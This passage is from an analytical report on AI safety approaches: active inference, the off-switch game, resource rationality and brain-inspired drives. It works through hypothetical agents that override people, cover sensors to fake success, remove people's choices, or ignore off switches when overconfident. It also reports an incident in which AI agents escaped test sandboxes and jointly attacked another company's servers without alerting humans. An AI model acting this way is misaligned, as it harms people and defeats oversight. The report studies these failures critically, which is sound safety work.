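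Minimising G therefore means pursuing preferred outcomes and information together. Da Costa and colleagues define risk over hidden states instead of outcomes, which makes the second expression only a lower bound on G.

The agent then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−G). De Vries adds a prior for habitual plans and a penalty for departing from what the agent has learned to predict. The result has the same exponential form as the KL-limited policy, with habit replacing the base policy.

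In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) use a small maze to show the effect of information gain. One arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, and an agent that enters either arm is stuck there. A third location holds a cue that shows where the cheese is. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't reason that reading the cue now will help it find the cheese later.

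Suppose the agent's preferred probabilities are 0.8 for cheese, 0.02 for a shock and 0.09 for each of the two cue signals. Entering an arm blindly then scores 2.07 nats and visiting the cue scores 2.41. Lower scores are better, so an agent without curiosity would gamble on an arm. But the cue also supplies one bit of information, or 0.69 nats, which lowers its score to 1.71, so a curious agent visits the cue first.

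This result depends on how the designer describes the maze. Wilson and colleagues treat what the agent finds in an arm as a coin toss that reveals nothing else. If the cheese's location were a hidden state in the model, entering an arm would reveal it just as well as the cue does. The blind choice would then score 1.37, and the agent would take it. Treading on a mine yields as much information gain as using a mine detector, so any preference for the detector has to come from another part of the calculation.

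### Asking or overriding

The next example uses only the risk term, for an agent doing a job for someone. Its preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to a good outcome and 0.1 to a bad one. If it acts at once, each outcome has a probability of 0.5, and the risk is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If it asks the person first, the good outcome has a probability of 0.9, which matches its preferences exactly, so the risk is zero.

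But perhaps the agent could also secure the 0.9 by overriding the person, for example by locking them out of the controls so they can't interrupt. The risk of that plan is also zero, because the risk term compares distributions over outcomes, and asking and overriding lead to the same distribution. The risk term can distinguish the two plans only if the agent's preferences cover the means as well as the result. In the last column of the table, the agent also prefers, with probability 0.99, not to override anyone.

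| Plan | Chance of a good outcome | Risk: outcome only (nats) | Risk: outcome and means (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Override the person | 0.9 | 0 | 4.61 |

The agent now clearly favors asking, but if it chose between these two plans in proportion to exp(−G), it would still override the person one time in 100. The protection can also fail when the stakes are higher. Suppose the agent accepts the bad outcome with a probability of only 0.001 and is sure that the person's instructions will lead to it. Obeying then has a risk of 6.92 nats, while overriding the person and securing the good outcome still has a risk of 4.61, so the agent will usually override.

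The information term may also favour asking. If the person is equally likely to want either of two things, their answer provides 0.69 nats of information, while the agent learns nothing about what they want by overriding them. This makes asking twice as likely as overriding, other things being equal. The advantage disappears once the agent knows what the person wants, or if it can find out just as well by reading their messages. The habit term in de Vries's version helps if the agent has rarely overridden anyone, but this is the same protection that a good base policy provides.

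### Readable goals and explicit uncertainty

Advocates of active inference argue that it would make an agent's reasoning easier to inspect. Wilson and colleagues describe an agent that updates its beliefs, weighs plans against its preferences, and then acts, and an observer can examine every step. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* adds that investigators could query such a model directly and review its inferences after a failure. An inspector could notice before release that the example agent's preferences don't mention overriding people, and add the missing entry.

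This would be an advantage over a system whose goals nobody can locate. But inspectors still have to recognise what is missing, and the variables have to mean what their labels suggest. Da Costa and colleagues want agents to learn the structure of their models and many of their preferences from experience. They look for kinds of model that stay interpretable, but the categories an agent discovers for itself are unlabelled.

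It also matters whether the preferences are about observations or hidden states. Wilson and colleagues define them over observations, so the cleaning robot could satisfy a preference for seeing no dirt by covering its lens. The ambiguity term doesn't penalize this, because a covered lens gives the same image whatever the state of the floor, and an image that never varies contains no noise. Preferences over hidden states, which both Da Costa and colleagues and de Vries use, work better. A robot that prefers the floor to be clean will predict that covering the lens leaves the floor dirty. However, it must have an accurate model of how its camera relates to the floor and no incentive to corrupt that model.

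Explicit uncertainty is meant to tell the agent what to investigate. De Vries contrasts it with systems that reduce their uncertainty to a single number for surprise or novelty. That number shows that the system is uncertain but not what it is uncertain about, so the system can't work out which action would resolve the uncertainty. A football robot with a full set of beliefs can detect that it has lost sight of the ball and move to where it can see it before deciding whether to kick. People supervising the robot could use the same information, provided the beliefs are calibrated, but the single-peaked belief described above would show them no uncertainty.

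### How cautious is the risk term?

As Da Costa and colleagues argue, the risk term promotes caution by steering the agent away from outcomes that have a low probability under its preferences. But the penalty grows slowly as that probability shrinks, because it depends on the probability's logarithm. If the agent's preferences give a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, a plan with a 1% chance of causing it has a risk of only 0.08 nats, far less than the 0.51 nats for acting at once in the earlier example. An agent that chooses plans with probability proportional to exp(−G) would pick this plan nearly as often as a completely safe one.

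Making the catastrophe's preferred probability a million times smaller would raise the risk to only 0.22 nats. Setting it to zero would make the risk infinite for every plan that has any chance of causing the catastrophe. For most serious accidents, that would rule out almost everything the agent could do.

### Modelling other people

Da Costa and colleagues sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics to show how an agent could look after someone. In order of priority, these fictional laws forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and require it to protect itself. The sketch is meant as an illustration, not a solution. It defines a person's well-being as the log probability of the person's experience under that person's own model of the world, and harm as the negative of this. The agent infers the person's model, predicts how much harm each plan would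 lead to, and prefers plans that lead to less.

Only the First Law is built in. The agent might learn obedience because disobeying people harms them, and self-protection because a broken robot can't help anyone. An agent that obeys for this reason will disobey when it concludes that an order is bad for the person. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting what such agents can do until they understand people well enough. An agent that has learned to protect itself so that it can help people could also be harder to switch off.

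Defining harm as surprise also creates a problem, because someone who has lived with pain for years may fully expect it to continue, and relief would then surprise them. Defenders can reply that in active inference a person's model describes how things ought to go for them, and that nobody's model prefers pain. But the agent must then separate what people want from what they merely expect, which is hard when the theory puts both into one model. Wilson and colleagues keep beliefs and preferences apart in their agents, partly because philosophers have disputed whether the two can be merged.

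### The dark room

The best-known objection to this approach is that an agent that acts to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen to it.

Defenders answer that an agent's model includes the conditions it needs to survive. If an animal expects to eat on nine days out of ten, each day without food carries 2.3 nats of surprise. Curiosity also gives the agent a reason to move. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* describes a person locked in a large dark room who feels their way around to find out where they are. After touching a tail, some legs and a trunk, the person concludes that the room contains an elephant.

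Both replies answer the simple objection, but curiosity runs out once the agent has learned all it can about the room. After that, only its preferences can make it leave. An agent that preferred darkness and silence would stay, and it would minimise free energy just as well as the hungry animal does. The theory avoids the dark room by letting the designer choose the preferences, so it can't be used to decide which preferences are safe.

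A more general form of this objection applies to the free energy principle, the claim in physics from which Friston and others derive active inference. Da Costa and colleagues themselves call it a tautology that a system's most likely behaviour maximises the evidence for a model of that behaviour. *Designing Ecosystems* applies the principle to everything that exists, including rocks, whose interiors it says "know" that their surroundings are below the melting point of rock. Since the principle describes a burglar as well as it describes a nurse, the fact that it describes an agent gives no reason to expect that agent to behave well.

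Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, warn against crediting a system with beliefs and preferences only because someone can describe it in those terms. They also question whether the Markov blanket, the theory's statistical boundary between an agent and its surroundings, suits open systems whose edges keep shifting. De Vries accepts that reading a system's internal states as beliefs is an interpretation the physics doesn't require.

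This criticism matters less for an agent deliberately built around a preference distribution, because the distribution is in the code. It matters a great deal for other systems. According to *Designing Ecosystems*, all standard neural networks can be shown to minimise free energy, but that result doesn't make a network's preferences available to inspect.

### Where the curiosity comes from

Expected free energy resembles variational free energy applied to the future, but the two are not related directly enough to make curiosity simply a consequence of good inference. Variational free energy can be written as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the agent's belief has moved from its prior, and accuracy is how well the new belief explains the observation. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* presents risk as a plan's expected complexity and ambiguity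 as its expected inaccuracy.

This works if the calculation uses the belief that the agent holds before the new observations arrive. Perception, however, uses the belief that the agent holds afterwards. If the same rule applies to planning, with preferences over hidden states as the prior, the expected complexity is larger, because beliefs will move as the agent learns. The total becomes

risk + ambiguity + expected information gain.

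Information gain now has a plus sign, so it increases the total. An agent that minimised this total would have less reason to ask questions than one that ignored information gain.

De Vries recovers expected free energy by adding two priors to the agent's model. One favours plans that keep a wide range of future states open, and the other favours states in which observations are informative. With these priors, standard variational inference yields the risk and ambiguity terms exactly. De Vries concludes that no new principle is needed. This is true once a designer has accepted the priors, but the priors are what make the agent curious. Da Costa and colleagues instead derive the formula from physics, in a setting where, according to de Vries, the agent responds almost deterministically to its observations.

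An engineer can sensibly include a reward for information without deriving it from anything, but must then argue that it makes agents behave better, not that any intelligent system must have it.

### Overlap with reward maximisation

Active inference agents officially have no reward function. But if log p̂(o) is read as a reward, the second form of expected free energy is expected reward plus a bonus for information, as Da Costa and colleagues point out. *Designing Ecosystems* treats reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise reward, as a special case of active inference where the agent is almost indifferent to every outcome except one, called reward. Gardner and Baulin note that the two approaches are equivalent under certain assumptions, and that encoding beliefs and preferences explicitly may need more computation than learning a policy directly.

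Because of this overlap, active inference still has the proxy problem. A designer can forget something in a preference distribution as easily as in a reward function. Ordinary reward maximisers can also show curiosity. In the maze, one that planned two steps ahead would visit the cue first because the cue leads to the cheese. De Vries agrees that reinforcement learning can handle uncertainty and exploration, and claims only that active inference does so with one objective instead of several added parts.

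A reward maximiser always prefers a better chance of the good outcome, but the risk term is lowest when the outcome probabilities match the agent's preferences. For the agent that prefers a good outcome with probability 0.9, a plan that guarantees it has a risk of 0.11 nats, while a plan that achieves it with probability 0.9 has zero risk. This matters for safety because, on risk alone, the agent has no reason to take extreme measures to gain the last 10%. *Designing Ecosystems* borrows Simon's term "satisficing" for this kind of behaviour. How far the full calculation favours satisficing also depends on the ambiguity term. If the outcome is noisy even when the agent knows the state, ambiguity counts against the 0.9 plan, and the agent can end up preferring the guaranteed outcome.

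### Control as a way to reduce uncertainty

According to *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, maximising model evidence amounts to "making the world as predictable as possible". The intended route is cooperation, in which people and machines come to share a model and can therefore predict each other. But an agent can also make people predictable by taking away their choices.

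Suppose a care robot would like its owner to eat salad. It assigns preferred probabilities of 0.7 to salad and 0.1 to each of three other lunches, while the owner is equally likely to choose any of the four. Leaving the choice open scores 1.82 nats before counting information, where lower is better. If watching the owner choose reveals as much as possible, the information gain is 1.39 nats and the score falls to 0.43. Stocking the kitchen with only salad scores 0.36, so the robot removes the choice even when watching would be as informative as possible. Once it has nothing more to learn about the owner's habits, the gap between the two options widens to 1.46 nats.

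A preference for leaving people free to choose would solve this, as a preference against overriding people did earlier. But designers would need to anticipate every form of control the agent might discover. The agent's preferences in this example are also reasonable, so an inspector might well approve them.

Seeking information can also increase an agent's power. Wilson and colleagues measure this power as empowerment, the most information an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. In their maze, the agent starts with one bit of empowerment because the two arms look the same to it, which effectively leaves it two options. After reading the cue, it can distinguish all three actions, and its empowerment rises to about 1.585 bits. If it had entered an arm first, its empowerment would have fallen to zero.

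Wilson and colleagues conclude that as agents gain empowerment, governance must move from external constraints to shaping the agents' preferences. The maze can't support a conclusion that broad, since knowing more doesn't by itself get an agent past locks and access controls. But the agent that checks first in the maze also ends up with more options, which shows why reducing uncertainty works against the limits discussed earlier in the argument for bounded agents.

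### The off-switch game

Expected free energy rewards an agent for resolving its uncertainty. A different theory gives a reason for an agent to remain correctable while it is uncertain about what people want. In the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the agent off. The action is worth u to the person, who knows u. The agent doesn't know u, but it wants what the person wants.

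Suppose an action's value, u, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, the person will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it otherwise, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The agent leaves the off switch alone because the person's decision contains information that the agent lacks. In general, waiting is worth the expected value of max(u, 0), which is never less than the value of deciding beforehand.

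The incentive disappears if the agent is certain. If it is sure that u is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so even the slightest penalty for delay will make it act.

Human error also weakens the incentive to wait. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to u being +10, and let ε be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. Waiting is then worth 10(p − ε) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Waiting is better only if 1 − p is greater than ε, meaning the agent thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. If the person errs 5% of the time, the agent will stop deferring once it is more than 95% confident that u is +10.

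That would be reasonable if the agent's confidence were justified. But suppose it is 98% confident when actions of this kind turn out well only 70% of the time. The agent estimates that acting is worth 9.6 and waiting 9.3, so it ignores the off switch and acts. Acting is actually worth 4 and waiting 6.5, so the agent should have given the person the chance to use the switch.

Reducing uncertainty about the objective is therefore useful as long as the agent's confidence grows no faster than its accuracy. Asking the person questions usually helps, because it lets the agent propose better actions. More evidence does harm when the agent's model leaves out what the person wants, because the agent will become confident in the best of the wrong answers. An agent has reason to defer for longer when the stakes are high. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01,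 an agent with the same fallible supervisor should still wait, because the expected value of waiting is 8.9 and that of acting is −0.1.

An active inference agent gets this protection only if its designers treat what the person wants as a hidden state to learn about. An agent with a fixed preference distribution is like the player who already knows u, however uncertain it is about everything else. Even with the right hidden state in the model, the information term doesn't distinguish between learning what the person wants and learning how the off switch works, since both reduce uncertainty.

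## What studies of people and animals show

The evidence so far has come from equations and invented examples, which theorists can compare with real brains. For each principle, it matters whether brains follow it and whether following it makes people and animals easier to predict or steer. The first doesn't guarantee the second, since a gambler could make the best possible use of his limited computation and still place bets that no one can predict.

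### Thinking only as long as it pays

Resource rationality is the theory that minds make the best use of the limited computation they have. Tom Griffiths, a Princeton professor who works on it, relates it to bounded optimality, an idea from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Resource rationality is about finding the best way to decide, given that thinking takes time and effort, rather than finding the best action, as in classical theory.

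Anchoring is the tendency of people who have just considered an arbitrary number to give estimates too close to it. Griffiths and the psychologist Falk Lieder explain this as a sensible decision to stop thinking. In a simplified version, a person starts from an anchor that is 64 too high, and each round of thought halves the remaining error. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error in the final estimate and 3 points for each round of thought. The fourth round reduces the error from 8 to 4, saving 4 points, but a fifth would save only 2, so the person stops at an estimate that is 4 too high. In a hurry, when each round loses the person 10 points, the same person stops after two rounds and is 16 too high.

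An observer who knows the anchor can predict the direction of the error without knowing the details of the person's reasoning. But whoever chooses the anchor also gains some control over the answer. If the hurried person starts 64 too low instead of 64 too high, the final estimate shifts by 32. Salespeople who name a high opening price use the same weakness. The bias makes people easier to steer, including by those who have no right to steer them.

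Critics object that resource rationality can explain any behaviour after the fact, because the theorist can choose whatever penalty for thinking makes the behaviour look optimal. In this example, a final error of 4 is optimal if each round carries a penalty of between 2 and 4 points, and an error of 16 is optimal if the penalty is between 8 and 16, so either result would seem to confirm the theory.

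The theory can be tested if the theorist must use the same cost per round of thinking to make a new prediction. Suppose an experimenter doubles the payment for accuracy, so that the person now loses 2 points for each unit of error. If the cost is between 2 and 4 points, the theory predicts that the person will think for one more round and finish with an error of 2. If the error stays at 4, this version of the theory is wrong. Only predictions of this kind are useful for safety, because a supervisor needs to know what an agent will do before it acts.

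Limits also make it harder to work out what someone wants. Griffiths imagines a superintelligent system trying to infer people's goals from their behaviour. It would see that people have not cured cancer and could wrongly conclude that they don't want to. He compares this with trying to understand what his small children want. People supervising an AI agent with limited computation would face the same difficulty. If the agent skips a safety check, they can't tell from the omission alone whether it doesn't value the check or ran out of time.

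### Habit and the unusual case

Limited memory, like limited time, affects choice. To respond differently to every situation, an agent has to carry information from what it perceives to what it does. Policy compression, a theory associated with Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman, penalises the agent for using that information. The best policy then has the same exponential form as the KL-limited agent's, except that the agent's average behaviour, or habit, replaces the base policy.

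Suppose one of four lights comes on at random. The left button is correct for three of the lights and the right button for the fourth, and a correct press earns 1 point. The table shows the best policy for different values of β, which again sets how much reward matters relative to the penalty for using information.

| β | Information used (bits) | Errors on the three common lights | Errors on the rare light |
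|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 2.7% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| No limit | 0.81 | 0% | 0% |

At β = 1 the agent ignores the lights and always presses left, which is correct three times out of four. At β = 2, 88% of its presses are correct overall, but it still gets the rare light wrong two times in five. Many drivers make a similar mistake when they set out for a shop on a Saturday and find themselves on the road to work.

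This qualifies the claim that limits make agents predictable. An observer can predict the compressed agent very well most of the time, because it mostly repeats its usual behaviour. But if the rare light means "stop", the limit makes the agent harder to steer when steering matters most. A designer can offset this by heavily penalising missed stop signals, but only if the designer knows in advance which rare signals are important.

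### What attention leaves out

In a film by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, two teams pass basketballs while viewers count one team's passes. A person in a gorilla suit walks through the game, and many viewers never notice.

One explanation is the biased-competition account of attention, in which objects in view compete for limited capacity in the brain. The viewer's task biases this competition towards the players, but a sudden movement or a bright colour can bias it too. So there is good reason to think that human attention is a bottleneck of the kind described earlier, and that goals help determine what gets through.

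The bottleneck makes people somewhat predictable. Someone who knows that a viewer is counting passes can guess what she is likely to miss, and can help her notice a gorilla by telling her to watch for one. But a viewer absorbed in counting could just as easily miss a supervisor waving at her to stop. An observer who reads the contents of the bottleneck will also learn nothing about the gorilla, because information about it never entered the bottleneck.

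Some animals have a separate route for urgent signals. Byrnes describes one in mice in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. An expanding dark shape overhead is often a bird of prey, and mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to another that makes them run. Byrnes argues that the visual cortex couldn't do this because it learns its categories from experience, so the genome can't specify in advance which of its neurons will represent birds. He also cites evidence that the human brainstem draws newborns' attention to faces.

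An engineer might copy this arrangement by giving a stop signal its own detector, separate from the agent's learned attention. The detector would have to rely on a fairly crude cue, as the mouse's does. Anyone who knew the cue could trigger the detector, and it would miss threats that didn't match the cue.

Innate attention can also shape what an animal later learns. An essay on Byrnes's theory in the magazine Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn to follow another person's gaze. The model starts with a simple detector for events in which one object makes another move. It labels the likely mover a "hand", and since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, it can use hands to learn the direction of gaze. The model shows that a simple bias could lead to a useful social skill, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way.

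### Prediction errors and curiosity

Predictive coding is harder to establish. Brains certainly compute some prediction errors. The essay in Asterisk notes that some dopamine neurons respond in ways that closely parallel reward-prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. Its best example comes from young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. The young bird's dopamine neurons respond when a note comes out closer to the memorised song, or further from it, than before.

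These signals help an animal learn what is rewarding or how to sing. Predictive coding is the broader claim that brain areas mainly pass on errors during ordinary perception, including when there is no reward and nothing to practise. The songbird findings are compatible with that claim but don't test it.

A more direct test of predictive coding would compare how sensory neurons respond to expected and unexpected inputs. A weaker response to a repeated sound isn't enough evidence, because the neurons may simply be fatigued. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by strictly alternating two tones and then repeating one of them. The repeat is unexpected, so predictive coding implies a stronger response to it, while fatigue implies a weaker one. Even a clear result would leave open how much of the signaling between brain areas consists of prediction errors, which matters most for comparisons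 with AI.

The songbirds also complicate the idea that reducing error makes an animal predictable. When a male sings to a potential mate, the circuits that correct him during practice suppress their error signals, and he performs the song as he has learned it. An observer who had watched him only in practice would expect him to keep correcting himself. Defenders of active inference could answer that the bird's model gives errors less weight during courtship. That may be right, but a theory that lets the weight of an error vary by situation is open to the same objection as resource rationality. Its defenders have to specify the weights before they observe the behaviour.

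Curiosity is the behaviour closest to uncertainty reduction as a goal. Byrnes thinks humans have an innate drive for it and that a human-like AI would need one early in training, when it knows too little to see why information is useful. Later, the AI could seek information because it had learned that information helps. But he doubts that curiosity alone would lead anywhere useful. An agent with no other drive might study ever deeper patterns in cloud shapes and ignore people. He suggests that infants avoid this partly because innate circuits direct their attention to faces and speech.

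### How hunger controls behaviour

The best evidence that a brain can steer itself comes from its innate drives, most clearly hunger. AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, become active when an animal needs food. Stimulating them can make a well-fed mouse look for food and eat. This is steering as this report uses the term, because someone outside the animal has changed what it is trying to do.

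When an animal is undernourished, Byrnes writes, innate circuits make it feel hungry, begin to reward the cortex for getting food, slow growth and fertility, and make the animal less sensitive to pain. The neurons in these circuits don't contain a plan for finding food, but the rest of the brain can use everything it has learned about where food is and how to reach it. It is therefore easier to predict that a hungry mouse will look for food than to predict which way it will go.

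Drives also help animals learn. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) reports a newly described pathway in which specialised neurons trigger dopamine release in the left amygdala, which helps the brain associate flavours with nutrients. An animal that can learn which flavours go with nourishment doesn't need an innate list of nourishing foods.

Hunger is also a homeostatic goal, so a meal reduces it. An animal that has eaten enough can turn to something else, unlike an agent designed to keep increasing its score. Researchers have tried similar goals in simulated agents, but animal behavior shows one limit of this approach. A full stomach removes the reason to seek food now but not the reason to hoard it for later, as squirrels do when they bury nuts.

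### Learning and steering

Byrnes generalises from cases like hunger to the whole brain. He assigns more than 90% of its volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. It carries out innate reactions, such as goosebumps in the cold, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. In Byrnes's simplified example, a human brainstem rewards social status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so two similar learning subsystems end up with very different skills.

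This resembles the old idea of a "lizard brain" beneath a more rational one, which Byrnes rejects as wrong about both anatomy and evolutionary history. He points out that the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of the cortex. He thinks both subsystems are ancient and have grown more complex.

The essay in Asterisk gives some evidence for the division. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That would make sense if innate rules need many specialised parts while learning needs a more uniform structure. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice are reunited. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of their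 main learning centre.

The findings on mice show that hypothalamic circuits influence social behaviour as well as feeding. The variety of cell types is weaker evidence, since a region could contain many kinds of cell for reasons unrelated to training the cortex.

Byrnes's theory also has to explain how innate circuits can respond to things they can't represent. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but no gene could specify the concept "admired colleague". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors, possibly hundreds or thousands. Each one receives signals from many learned concepts and learns to predict a particular innate reaction, such as crying or goosebumps. Connections from concepts that help the prediction survive, while the others weaken. Eventually the thought of the colleague can predict the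 reaction, and the steering subsystem can use that prediction to determine what to reward.

Learning could extend an innate reaction such as laughter to abstract situations. In Byrnes's account, an infant laughs when innate circuits detect slight danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling. Researchers have found circuits for this in tickled rats. As the child grows, its Thought Assessor learns to predict the same mixture of safety and threat in more abstract situations, so the person also comes to laugh at jokes or out of nervousness. The essay in Asterisk endorses the general approach but says the details of the theory are far from validated.

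If Byrnes is right, a designer who controls the innate drives doesn't fully control what those drives become attached to. Two children with the same capacity for shame may grow up ashamed of different things because they learned different concepts from the people around them. If an AI system learned this way, its developers would need to monitor it throughout training.

### Knowing and caring

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Anthony Zador uses this kind of evidence to argue for a different approach to AI safety. He argues that in biological brains, a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. He contrasts this with language models, which learn mostly from huge volumes of text and are finally trained with rewards for helpful and harmless behaviour.

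His main example is an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI were taking a cybersecurity test. The agents broke out of their separate environments and began to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but it went back to work after another agent urged it on. A few agents withdrew, but almost none tried to alert a human.

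Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and didn't care. He defines "knowing" and "caring" by what a system does, which avoids arguing about its feelings. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it counts as caring if that fact changes what it does.

Human behavior provides good evidence that someone can understand others without caring about them. Byrnes discusses high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and other people well but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. Learning more about what hurts people would not make up for the missing instincts. This supports Zador's diagnosis, since a model can learn a lot about ethics from text without that knowledge governing its actions.

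By Zador's definition, the agents that walked away may have cared, and the one that objected cared at least briefly, but its motive didn't last under pressure from another agent. People also drop objections when colleagues urge them to carry on, so giving AI agents human social instincts might reproduce this failure. Hunger is a better model of a durable motive, since nobody can talk a starving person out of being hungry, but nobody has shown that concern for others could be as durable.

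Some evolutionary evidence supports Zador's claim about size. Byrnes reports that the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the learning cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of brain volume in frogs, 45% in crocodiles, 51% in chickens, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. People still eat when they are hungry and pull away from pain, so a small steering system has evidently continued to influence a much larger learning system.

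However, the steering system also changed as the learning system grew. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to adjust them to each other, and animals whose drives failed badly left fewer descendants. An AI developer who makes a model ten times larger has no such history of correction. The comparison between species also concerns drives that serve the animal itself, while an AI's drives would have to serve people.

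### Proposals to copy the drives

An AI with several drives would need a way to balance them. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador argued that the usual engineering solution, which is to multiply each objective by a fixed weight and add the results, is brittle. For example, a household robot might earn 1 point for each clean dish and 100 for dealing with a fire. If there are 150 dirty dishes and it has time for only one job, it will wash the dishes and ignore the fire. If the fire's value is raised to 10,000, even a 2% chance of fire will outweigh all the dishes, and the robot will stop washing them whenever someone burns toast.

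Animals change their priorities with their circumstances. A hungry animal puts food first until a predator appears, and then it runs. An engineer could write conditions like this into a robot's reward function, but would have to revise them every time the robot acquired a new goal. Zador thinks biology has an architecture that lets evolution add new objectives that work with the old ones. He would copy that architecture but choose different objectives. A robot need not value its survival as highly as people do, and he points out that an ant readily sacrifices itself for its colony.

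He also admits that nobody knows how animals manage this, so engineers have hunger as an example of what they want but no method yet for building it. Middlebrooks observed that people who build cognitive architectures have found coordinating the modules harder than building them, and Zador agreed.

Other proposals start by identifying the drives. The 2024 roadmap proposes inferring the brain's loss functions, which engineers could then modify and build into AI. The essay in Asterisk suggests comparing the steering circuits of closely related species with different social instincts. If one species helps its neighbours and a close relative doesn't, the differences between their circuits may show what produces the helping. The essay also connects this research with Geoffrey Hinton's hope that something like maternal instinct could make a powerful AI protect people, just as that instinct lets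 a baby influence a far more capable mother.

According to the essay, this would probably require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years of work, and the results might not apply to a superintelligent system. Griffiths's problem also applies to inferring drives from behaviour. A person who walks past someone in trouble may lack sympathy, or may not have noticed because they were concentrating on something else, such as counting basketball passes. In the second case, researchers who ignored the limits on attention would wrongly infer a lack of sympathy.

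Even a complete understanding of the brain would not put human drives into machines. Byrnes distinguishes drives that an AI might need for general intelligence, such as curiosity, from those that humans happen to have, such as compassion, and the many others that a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects developers to include the drives that make a system work and to add their own. Social instincts would appear only if researchers worked out how they function and then persuaded developers to use them. Byrnes says nobody knows how to build a drive to do whatever a supervisor wants, though that might seem simpler.

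Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) argues that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is different from language models and more powerful. The essay in Asterisk acknowledges that the division between learning and steering may be much less relevant if language models remain the dominant kind of AI.

The philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025) raises a more basic objection in *On the possibility of deep alignment*. He argues that copying the brain's cost functions would capture only half of what motivates a living thing. The other half is the spontaneous physical variability of a living body, which produces action from within and is suppressed as noise in digital computers. In his view, a digital agent with a copied drive would still not truly want anything, and this lack of real motivation helps explain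 why AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards.

Zador's definition of caring lets engineers avoid part of this objection. If a robot reliably stops when it detects that it is about to hurt someone, the person is safe whether or not the robot has real desires. Kiefer could reply that a robot without real desires will not stop reliably. But living things also exploit flaws in their own rewards, which is a problem for that reply.

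### When drives go wrong

Addictive drugs act on the brain's reward system without providing the benefits that rewards normally accompany. The user learns to seek the drug, much as the cleaning robot might learn to cover its lens. The essay in Asterisk describes addiction as a possible failure of the brain's internal teaching, in which the system that evaluates things gets stuck. The person may know that the drug is ruining their life and still seek it.

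This makes Zador's case for durable wants less reassuring. The same firm control that keeps a healthy person eating can keep an addicted person looking for drugs, using all their intelligence and knowledge to find them. A durable drive is safe only if it is aimed at the right thing, and it may be especially hard to correct if it isn't. Having several drives helps, because pain, hunger or love for a child can pull against the addiction, but people with all of these drives still become addicted.

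Conflict between drives also makes behavior harder to predict. A mouse that smells both food and a predator may approach or run away, depending on how hungry and how frightened it is. An observer can't see how strong each drive is and has to guess what the mouse will do. If engineers built an AI with explicit drives, they could read the strength of each one directly. They would still need to know how the drives combine, which Zador says biologists have not worked out.

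People can also adopt goals that their drives don't specify. *inner alignment in the brain*, a post on LessWrong, observes that the neocortex creates explicit goals for itself. It suggests that we can therefore ask of brains, too, whether a trained system's goals match those its training was meant to produce. A hunger striker feels hunger as strongly as anyone but refuses food for a political aim. Steering signals helped shape the mind that chose this aim, but they don't control the choice. A sufficiently capable AI might likewise come to treat its innate drives as discomforts to endure.

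Finally, drives that respond to other individuals give those individuals a means of control. Hinton values maternal instinct because it lets a weak baby direct a strong adult. But the instinct responds to cues that others can imitate. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest and grown larger than the warbler. Anyone who learned to fake signs of human distress could similarly control an AI that responded to those signs.

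## Experiments with small simulated agents

It is hard to tell what any one mechanism contributes in an animal, because all of its mechanisms are already in place. In a simulated agent, researchers can add or remove a single mechanism and measure the difference. They have done this with models of attention and with the preferences of active inference agents. The simulated worlds are very simple, and the smallest has nine squares.

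### The attention schema

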